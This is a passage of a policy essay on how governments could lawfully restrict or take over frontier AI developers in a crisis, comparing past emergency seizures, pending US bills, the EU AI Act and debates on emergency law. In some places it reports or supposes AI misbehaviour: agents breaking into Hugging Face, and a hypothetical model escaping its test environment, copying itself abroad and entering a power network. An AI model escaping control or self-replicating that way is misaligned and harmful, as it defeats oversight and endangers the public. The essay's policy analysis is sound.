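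Strictly speaking, the Swiss government broke no rule, because the constitution allows emergency ordinances and nothing obliged it to carry out the plan. But the plan was supposed to make such an improvised rescue unnecessary. Officials feared that trying the plan for the first time on a bank of that size could spread panic. A parliamentary inquiry later criticized the rules for focusing too much on Switzerland when the bank operated worldwide. The inquiry blamed the bank's managers for the crisis and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it (Swiss Parliament (2024)). The plan may still have been useful as a fallback. According to Swissinfo, the head of the Swiss financial regulator argued that preparation had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier.

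The lower house of the Swiss parliament voted against the financial guarantees for the Credit Suisse rescue in April 2023, but the government had already committed the money. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for wiping out about 16.5 billion francs of the bank's bonds in the rescue. The regulator appealed. Neither the vote nor the ruling undid the bank's merger with UBS.

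Britain used an ordinary law instead of emergency ordinances in April 2025. The government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner was about to let its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe close, and was worried because a cold furnace is very hard to restart. Ministers already had a standby law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, but could use it only if the emergency was serious enough. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, proposed a new law and told the House of Commons that it broadly copied the powers of the 2004 act. He said he was asking for Parliament's consent rather than trying to meet the act's threshold (Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill*).

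Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday, April 12. The bill reached the Commons at 11 a.m., the Lords passed it without amendment, and it became law that day. It let the minister direct the company's board and workforce, ensure staff were paid, and order raw materials for the furnaces. The law did not transfer ownership, though Reynolds said nationalization "remains on the table", according to PoliticsHome's *Bill To Save British Steel Passes In One Day*.

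British ministers asked for the new powers in public and elected members voted on them, but the haste affected the resulting law. Reynolds explained that a bill about British Steel alone would have required a much slower procedure, so the government wrote a more general law on steel companies. The law has no expiry date. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* also objects that it contains "disguised legislation", meaning powers that ministers can use without scrutiny by Parliament.

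The threshold in the 2004 act therefore did little to restrain a government with a large majority in Parliament. American presidents usually face more institutions that can block them, but Congress can also move quickly when frightened. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal route | Time to act | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
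| Railroads, 1917 | Followed: wartime clause from 1916 | Nearly nine months after entering the war | Congress returned them after 26 months |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Bypassed: Taft-Hartley Act and other laws | Hours before the strike | Yes, by the Supreme Court after 55 days |
| Surveillance, 2001 | Bypassed: exclusive-means clause in FISA | Weeks after the attacks | Ended after more than five years; Congress then permitted much of it |
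| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Newly written: emergency ordinances in place of the prepared plan | One weekend | Not the merger; a court ruled against the bond write-off |
| British Steel, 2025 | Newly written: special law in place of the 2004 act | One day in Parliament | Not in 2025 |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Followed: 1952 law, used for the first time | At once, by ministerial order | Minister suspended the order after 50 days |

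In the six famous cases, governments that left the legal route more often found or made another law than openly defied the law. Only Truman's lawyers admitted that they had no statute to rely on, and they lost. The Bush administration relied on a resolution about military force, the Dutch minister on an act from 1952, and the Commerce Department on export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. A government taking over an AI developer would probably also cite a statute, even if nobody had written it with AI in mind. The cases cannot show how often governments keep to the legal route, because a government that follows its own procedure rarely becomes famous for it.

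If Congress passed an exclusive-means clause that said only that the ladder is the sole lawful route, officials could argue that an older or later law is an exception. The clause would be stronger if it named the laws officials are most likely to invoke, such as the Defense Production Act and the export control statute, and said that they do not authorize the takeover of a developer. But if the list were too long, it could leave officials without a power they needed in an emergency the ladder did not cover.

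Delay is a poor excuse for bypassing a legislature, because legislatures have passed emergency laws within a day. That speed also makes rules agreed in advance easier to replace, so they restrain a government only as long as enough legislators want to keep them. Rules already in force would still give those legislators something to compare a new bill with, such as an end date or a right to compensation that the government had left out.

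A court fully restored the legal route only in the steel case, where the seizure was public, the owners could sue, and the danger was serious but not overwhelming. Even then, the government held the mills for almost eight weeks. If officials had copied an AI developer's model weights by then, a court could not undo the seizure as completely. A ladder could address this by forbidding officials to move the weights off the company's computers until a judge had approved the takeover, unless leaving them there would be dangerous.

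## What do current laws and bills commit governments to?

In early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills that would tie federal powers over frontier developers to stated conditions. Any bill that had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2027 would lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The texts give a fair idea of which levels of intervention legislators are willing to propose.

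The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan presented it as an alternative to existing federal governance, which she called "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford (2026), *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). She announced a revised version in November.

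Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for advanced models, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on October 16.

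| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Length of an order | Burden of proof | Court review | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Secretary, at a hearing in the department | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. | Suspension of a model's development, release and internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous model | Federal government | — | — | — | Block on a model |
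| SAFE AI Act draft | Model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | — | — | — | Emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator | No release until approval | — | — | Refusal of a license |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | — | Government | The court rules before any block | Block on a model |

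A dash marks a detail that is absent from Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

Under the lower tiers of the July bill, a company's duties grow with its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the department. Officials may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they cannot subject a particular company to these duties by lowering a threshold.

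At the highest tier, which depends on danger instead of size, the commerce secretary may suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

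Because the threshold applies to each incident separately, a model could help criminals carry out a hundred cyberattacks costing $50 million each, or $5 billion in total, without reaching it. A developer must report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, but the secretary can issue an emergency order only if the escape threatens harm on the catastrophic scale. Between these two steps, the emergency section has no equivalent of the illustrative ladder's supervision rung. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the secretary could not suspend a model because of what the Pentagon was lawfully doing with it.

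The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because this definition refers to the risk and not the disaster itself, the secretary could argue that a risk that exists today qualifies, even if the disaster is years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

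Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too close. Suppose the secretary serves the order on day 0. It takes effect at once. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and rule within another 30 days. A developer that waited until day 10 might get its ruling on day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45 at the latest, so the secretary would then have five days to replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times by making a new written finding, without a vote in Congress.

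The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office emphasizes that the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. But the secretary may appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, and needs only "adequate evidence". A judge may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This standard favors the government, and in practice the developer has to show what was wrong with the decision.

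Until a final order exists, the bill lets courts review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order expire on day 45, a court might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill they would have ended before a judge could look at the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off in two ways, because it would have received the department's evidence for its hearing and the order would have had to state what would end the restriction. Congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days, but the secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

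These protections mostly guard against overreach. To guard against inaction, the bill requires a verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary "may" then issue an order, but the emergency section sets no deadline for deciding and does not require the secretary to explain a refusal. An under secretary for AI security would advise on the decision but could not block it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes this post and lets the secretary choose who fills it. The secretary, the cabinet officer who sent the June letter, would therefore make the final decision.

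### What the exclusive-means clause leaves untouched

The official summary calls the emergency section "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is stronger than most earlier clauses of this kind because it names the president and provides that no other law authorizes such a restriction unless that law "expressly refers to this section". That would make it much harder to do what the Bush administration did when it cited a resolution about military force to justify wiretaps. A restriction that bypasses the section is unenforceable, and the developer can ask the district court to stop it.

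But the clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gives another reason can still use another law. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have cited the same export rules and sent the same letter. Anthropic would then have had to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of his real reason, and the government would have held most of the evidence.

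Several other powers would survive for the same reason:

- The Pentagon could still designate a company a supply-chain risk, because the stated ground is the security of military purchasing.
- The president could still use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first, because the stated ground is the needs of national defense.
- Officials could still ask a developer to delay a model under the voluntary testing framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. A developer that agreed to a delay would have little reason to sue, and since the framework is unpublished, outsiders could not tell which danger officials had in mind.

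The scope of both the emergency power and the clause also depends on what "imminent" means. If any present risk of a large disaster counts, the secretary can use the power more often, but officials will find it harder to claim that a restriction falls outside the section. If the disaster itself has to be close, both the power and the clause cover fewer cases, and officials can still use export controls for every lesser danger. A developer that argues for a narrow trigger could therefore weaken its own protection against improvised restrictions.

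The clause could also conflict with other bills. In July a bipartisan group cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when it introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). If Congress passed both bills as separate laws, a court would have to decide whether the shutdown power still applied to imminent risks. Congress could avoid this by mentioning the FRONTIER Act's emergency section in the other law.

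It is less clear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the clause. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of the new version on November 19, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the government could still block dangerous models under the revision, but do not mention an exclusive-means clause. If the new version kept the sentence about exclusive means but dropped the one about other laws, officials could again present an older statute as an exception.

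The revision did change how the bill treats the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state AI laws so broadly. The July bill still stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of the bill, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. Without a Republican sponsor, the ladder would be less likely to pass, and a later Republican majority would have less reason to feel bound by it.

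### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft uses the same harm thresholds as the July FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first, with an order that a court may review weeks later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a court that the risk was imminent before blocking a model. The draft would also override some state laws and let evaluators work without a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

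Safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it arguably makes dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. He also fears that passing a weak law now would use up Congress's interest and delay a stronger law. A month before the draft leaked, ARI (2026) and other groups had sent Senate leaders their minimum demands. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models, and states to remain free to go further. Anthropic's draft conflicts most plainly with the last demand.

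Anthropic conceded part of this criticism, saying the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. That does not answer the objection to the court requirement. The company's experience in June suggests a defense of that requirement, since a judge would at least have asked to see the evidence before making it withdraw its models.

If the draft replaced existing powers, Hashim would be right that it would make a block harder than it is now. If officials could still send an export-control letter, the court procedure would be one more option. Having to go to a judge would not necessarily make a block too slow, because a court can issue a temporary order within hours when it has to. It would be harder to prove that a model threatens more than 50 lives before it has harmed anyone. The government would need good evidence of what the model can do, and much of that evidence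 would come from the developer or from evaluators who needed no license.

### Starting with the emergency power

The SAFE AI Act has the most complete set of graduated measures. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this power, combined with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

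The secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons would double five times in that period, so the first evaluators would be testing models that could handle tasks about 32 times as long as those Congress had in mind when it voted.

The order in which the provisions take effect also matters. For a year and a half, the secretary could stop a model but would not yet have the evaluators and standards needed to judge which models to stop. Decisions in that period would resemble improvisation, though with a clearer legal basis. The July FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. Its emergency section has no delayed start, but the department has 180 days to write its main rules and developers have a year to publish their frameworks. The secretary must prepare a technical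 assessment before a final order only if the department has already published methods for making one.

Legislators can defend this arrangement because hiring evaluators takes time, and a disaster could happen before they are ready. A better compromise might be to end the early emergency power when the evaluators start work, so that the secretary would then have to use their findings. As it is, a secretary used to acting without the evaluators may not be eager to start relying on them.

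Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. This gives some protection against a regulator's reluctance to act. But a regulator under pressure from an impatient company and its customers may approve too easily, and verification organizations rather than government staff would do much of the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, its main benefit would be letting other developers and the public read the rules.

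### Europe's powers

The European Union already has a ladder in force. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. American state laws such as California's mostly stop at reports and published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees as the center of an emerging consensus. The Commission can do considerably more:

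1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.
4. It can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.
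5. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines make these requests close to orders. A company with €40 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can review a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

Oddly, the law requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction but not for withdrawal or recall. For those stronger steps, it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". General principles of EU law, including proportionality, still apply, but the text gives a developer less guidance about a recall than about a milder measure. It also sets no end date for a restriction.

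The Act also does not require the Commission to escalate its enforcement. A scientific panel can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission may then evaluate the model, hold talks with the developer or accept binding promises instead of taking stronger action. The Commission used the same discretion in 2016 when it proposed fines of zero against Spain and Portugal.

European officials also have much less power over what happens before release. The Commission can keep a dangerous product out of Europe, but it cannot easily stop anyone from building one, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If a model escaped during training in California, the Commission might have no legal basis for acting against the developer, while the American bills that cover development or internal use could apply.

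### Does any text provide for a takeover?

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, mentions "potential nationalization" only as one of the options that the Department of Energy would prepare. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a much broader discussion draft from 2026, includes the same evaluation program and the same phrase. Neither would nationalize a company or authorize the department to do so.

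The binding requirements in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill are more modest. Developers would have to join the department's testing program and hand over any information it asked for, such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the ban depends on participation rather than test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could still sell a model that did badly on every test. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

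In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill, Kennedy's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act go no further than suspension, and Europe's go no further than a recall and a fine. Hashim and colleagues describe halts, licensing and limits on growth in the newer American bills, but no power to appoint administrators or acquire a company. The texts cover the first three rungs of the illustrative ladder fairly well, and the SAFE AI Act covers part of the fourth. None of them covers the fifth rung, temporary management, or the sixth, takeover.

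Drafters may have left out seizure powers on purpose. A company that disobeyed an order under the FRONTIER Act would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Few companies would risk those penalties for long. A published power to seize companies might also tempt a president to use it or frighten investors, though the takeover powers over nuclear plants apparently did not deter them.

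Penalties work only on a developer that can comply. They would not help much if its managers had lost control of its systems, or if hospitals needed the model to keep running after the company had collapsed. The July FRONTIER Act lets a judge issue any "order requiring compliance". Federal judges have occasionally appointed an outsider to run a failing institution, as one did in 2006 with medical care in California's prisons. A court might read the bill broadly enough to allow this, but the bill has no rules on who would run the company, for how long or with what compensation.

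The emergency section allows only suspensions and restrictions, and the exclusive-means clause makes that gap more awkward. If officials seized a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the company could argue that they had violated the clause by restricting its work on that ground without using the emergency section. If they instead cited military supply needs, the clause might not apply. The July bill would thus give officials a reason to hide the most serious justification for a takeover and rely on a law written for another purpose.

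## Would an AI crisis override any prior agreement?

Suppose Congress passed a complete ladder, including a lawful route to temporary management and takeover. On one view, which we can call the override thesis, this would make little difference in the worst emergencies, because a government facing a truly dangerous model would do whatever it thought necessary and find a legal justification later.

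### The case for the override thesis

The argument has four premises. The stakes would be so high that any penalty for breaking the rules would look trivial. A model could spread within hours, while hearings and votes take days or weeks. Much of the evidence would be secret, so outsiders could not tell a justified departure from a panicked one. A rival state might be only a few months behind, so officials would fear that any delay could let it take the lead. If all four are true, even a president who meant to follow the ladder would abandon it.

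Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known AI version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to pay little attention until superintelligence was close and then to mobilize very quickly, as governments did when Covid spread in early 2020. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build superintelligence, involving the leading companies. He based this forecast mostly on what officials would feel compelled to do, and much less on their legal authority to do it.

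By December 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast looked partly right. The US government had suddenly started to act in June, but it soon withdrew its most forceful measure, the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the companies were still private. His deadline has not passed, so he may yet be right about the project.

### Does law restrain presidents in an emergency?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who had earlier defended entrenched statutes, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to control a modern president. In a crisis, they say, Congress grants broad new powers after the event, and judges defer to officials who seem to know more. They think laws written in advance constrain presidents little more than Congress and judges do. According to Law & Liberty, the book treats the War Powers Act of 1973, which was meant to limit presidents'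 use of the armed forces without Congress, as having no practical force. Posner adds later examples in *The Executive Unbound, revisited*, including military action in Libya that many critics saw as a way around that act.

Posner and Vermeule think public opinion restrains presidents much more than law does. Voters cannot easily tell whether a president has good motives, so a president who wants their trust must do things that a badly motivated one would be unwilling to do, such as sharing power with opponents, publishing information or accepting limits in a statute. Even on this theory, then, a president might follow a ladder to earn the public's trust, but the ladder would fail when the public wanted the president to ignore it.

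Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, objects that Posner and Vermeule separate law and politics too sharply, when the two work together. His main example comes from September 2008, when the financial system was close to collapse. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had far more expertise than Congress and strong reasons to hurry, yet he went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve needed more money, and officials believed they had reached the limits of what they could legally do without Congress.

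Huq also cites the 2011 dispute over the federal debt limit. Posner and Vermeule publicly urged President Obama to borrow without Congress's approval, but he refused. Congress also stopped Obama from emptying the Guantánamo Bay prison by denying him the money to transfer prisoners. Huq admits that presidents do not always respect the law, and that a president's restraint can have political causes as well as legal ones.

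Huq's best examples involve spending, where Congress is unusually strong. An 1870 law, which now carries criminal penalties, forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The law could restrain a long takeover of an AI developer, because the government would have to pay for data centers and eventually compensate the owners. It would do much less to stop the government from blocking a model, which costs almost nothing and, as with Lutnick's June letter, does not require asking Congress for money.

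Critics also dispute Posner and Vermeule's view that vague legal standards, such as a ban on "arbitrary" agency decisions, are gaps that leave the president free to act. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that these standards have mostly strengthened judges, who can choose how closely to examine each decision. That discretion would help an AI developer only if judges were willing to use it during an emergency.

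### How strong are the four premises?

Even when the stakes are high, officials have a reason to break the rules only if doing so would prevent enough extra harm to outweigh the penalty. Suppose an escaped model would cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody acted, and the penalty for breaking the rules is equivalent to 25 units. If lawful measures would prevent 900 units and an unlawful takeover would prevent 910, officials would gain only 10 by breaking the law, so they have no reason to do it. If lawful measures would prevent only 300, officials would gain 610 by breaking the law and would almost certainly do so.

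A ladder is therefore more likely to survive if it gives officials strong powers at the start of an emergency but strictly limits how long those powers last. This won't always be enough, because frightened officials may overestimate what taking over a developer can do about copies of its AI that are already running elsewhere.

The need for speed is a good argument against requiring a hearing or a vote before officials act, but a poor one against requiring them to explain themselves a week later or setting an end date three months away. Improvising a seizure also takes time, because officials have to find a usable law, draft an order and work out whom to call. If a model can copy itself within minutes, neither agreed rules nor an improvised seizure will be fast enough, and the outcome will depend on security measures already in place.

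Secrecy does more damage, because an audience that cannot see the evidence cannot tell which departures are unjustified and punish only those. But officials would not control all the evidence in an AI crisis. The developer would hold much of it at first, and the cloud companies that rent out computing power might have some too. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", since Amazon reportedly alerted the government to the problem with Fable 5. Thousands of staff would also witness an open takeover, though not a quiet handover of model weights.

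Officials facing a close rival might seize a developer to speed up its work or protect its secrets, or they might overlook a failed safety test because stopping would let the rival catch up. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two would leave room for caution, but a lead of a month or two would not. Rivalry also makes it especially hard to enforce an end date for emergency control, because it may not end as a flood or a bank run does, and a government can say every 90 days that its rival is still close behind.

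The override thesis is therefore strongest when the law forbids something that would clearly help, or when officials can act without anyone finding out. It is weaker when officials already have the power they need and only want to avoid the conditions attached to it.

### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross accepts that officials will sometimes break the law in an emergency. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that they may do so when they believe it necessary, provided that they admit it openly. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the action. If it refuses, the officials may lose office, pay damages or go to prison.

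Gross wants to protect the law from being stretched. If government lawyers claim that an old statute permits a seizure and the courts agree, every later president can use the same reading. If officials instead admit to breaking the law, its meaning doesn't change. They also can't be sure that the public will forgive them, which gives them a reason not to break the law unless the danger is serious.

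President Lincoln came close to this in 1861, when he enlarged the army and navy without Congress's approval at the start of the Civil War. He told Congress what he had done and asked it to ratify his actions. Congress approved his military orders that August.

The main difficulty is that officials very rarely confess. Truman's lawyers did in the steel case and lost, which gave later presidents little reason to copy him. Ratification may also come too easily, because a frightened public that believes a takeover saved it will not look closely at whether the takeover was necessary.

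A ladder could include part of Gross's idea. It might require a president who departs from it to name the provision within two days, and end state control after 30 days unless Congress approves the departure. This would turn his proposal into an escape clause, since the law would now allow what he wanted to remain illegal. It would also give presidents more reason to disclose a departure, because doing so would make their control lawful for 30 days.

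### What emergency constitutions change

Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so they offer a much larger sample than American presidents do. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index from six features of these provisions. Part of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, such as whether the legislature must agree. The rest measures the powers it gains, such as suspending rights, taking property or censoring the media.

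Their earlier work found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions were more likely to declare emergencies, usually under ordinary statutes. Among countries with such provisions, governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made it easier. Both findings count against the view that written rules have no effect.

Covid then provided something like a natural experiment, since nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, compared up to 158 countries day by day. They found that how hard it was to declare an emergency no longer predicted which governments did so, but that governments were more likely to declare one when it would give them more additional power.

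They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. That goes too far, because in their own estimates declarations became more likely as recorded infections rose. But their main finding is a warning to anyone drafting a ladder, because generous powers on the top rungs may reduce the temptation to break the law but increase the temptation to declare that a trigger has been met.

Governments also used decrees instead of declaring emergencies. Among democracies whose leaders had weak powers to make law by decree, 79 percent declared an emergency. Where decree powers were strong, 41 percent did so if an emergency would add little to the government's powers, and 60 percent if it would add a lot. India, for example, imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. An American president who could restrict a model with an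 export-control letter would likewise have less reason to follow steps agreed in advance that came with hearings and deadlines.

The most direct test of whether a crisis would override prior agreements is how often governments break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, ran it in breach of the constitution or kept it going for too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

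The share would be far higher than 13 percent if crises always overrode the rules. But most of these emergencies were probably much milder than the AI crisis that the thesis describes, and a government whose constitution allows almost anything can stay within the law without restraining itself. Stricter procedures did not always help either, since Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful emergencies were more likely where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration. One possible reason is that governments ignore a procedure when they expect to lose the vote, which would also be a risk for a ladder that required supermajorities.

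The reassuring part of these results held up less well during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during Covid. The risk was also higher where the rule of law was better and where emergency provisions were more permissive. A country's good record in ordinary emergencies may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave in an unfamiliar one that affects everybody.

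Ginsburg and Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2021) argues instead that courts, legislatures and regional governments did a good deal to restrain national leaders during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that the many lawsuits also show how often leaders tried to exceed their powers. Pozen and Scheppele's *Executive Underreach* (2020) examines leaders who did too little, including Presidents Bolsonaro and Trump. An AI crisis could produce both overreach and underreach, perhaps in the same government.

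All this evidence has a serious limitation for an American ladder, which would be a statute. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt leave statutes out because governments can change them quickly in an emergency, so they do not really bind anyone. That reasoning fits Britain's steel law, which passed in one day, but it is too sweeping for the United States, where a repeal has to get past several veto points.

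Emergencies can also do lasting harm. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Existing trouble in some of these democracies may have caused both the emergency and the decline. Still, the result is a reason to care about how emergency control of an AI developer ends.

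### What happened in simulated AI races

Nobody has observed a government deciding whether to take over an AI developer during a catastrophe, but people have role-played that decision. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance.

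Players representing the US government seldom seized companies outright. When they wanted control, they usually formed public-private partnerships late in the game, and these very rarely involved the Defense Production Act. The companies often kept the final decision about whether to deploy the most powerful AI. The researchers think the companies escaped harsher treatment because they had become so rich and influential.

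The companies showed little caution at the end of the games. In almost every game, the person running it explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew about the risks and had spent much of the game discussing them. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better.

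Players in the games rarely agreed to slow down or build the technology together, and when they did, at least one important party usually cheated. This is the games' closest example of a prior agreement failing under pressure, and it supports the thesis that a crisis would override any such agreement. But these were deals between rivals that no court could enforce, whereas a ladder would be a domestic law.

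The games are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is. Their rules made American nationalization difficult by requiring extra checks to represent opposition in Congress and legal challenges, so players' rare success at it is unsurprising. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players also knew they were in the final round, with no reputation left to protect, which may partly explain why nobody delayed.

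Each turn represented about two years, so the games cannot show what officials would do within a few days. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still recommend that governments examine nationalization early and prepare legal options "with ample safeguards", so that no government has to nationalize in a hurry with little planning.

### One crisis with and without a ladder

The table follows a hypothetical crisis in which a developer discovers that a model has escaped its test environment and copied itself to rented servers. It compares the government's response under the illustrative ladder with an improvised one. In both, the president orders a takeover of the company's management on day three. Under the ladder, this order overrides the agreed rules, because they allow temporary management only after a finding of imminent risk of mass deaths, and nobody has made that finding.

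| Day | With a ladder | Without a ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports the escape to a duty officer named in the rules | The developer's lawyers discuss whether to tell the government, and which department |
| 1 | Inspectors who already know the company arrive with its latest test results | The developer calls an official it knows, and several departments claim the lead |
| 2 | Inspectors and cloud companies shut down some copies, but others appear abroad | Officials get their first technical briefing while lawyers search for a usable power |
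| 3 | A copy enters an electricity company's network, and the president sends in administrators without the required finding | The same break-in happens, and the president sends in administrators under the Defense Production Act |
| 10 | Officials must publish their reasons for skipping the finding | The developer asks a court whether the act permits the takeover |
| 93 | The administrators' powers lapse unless Congress extends them | Nothing in the order says when the administrators must leave |

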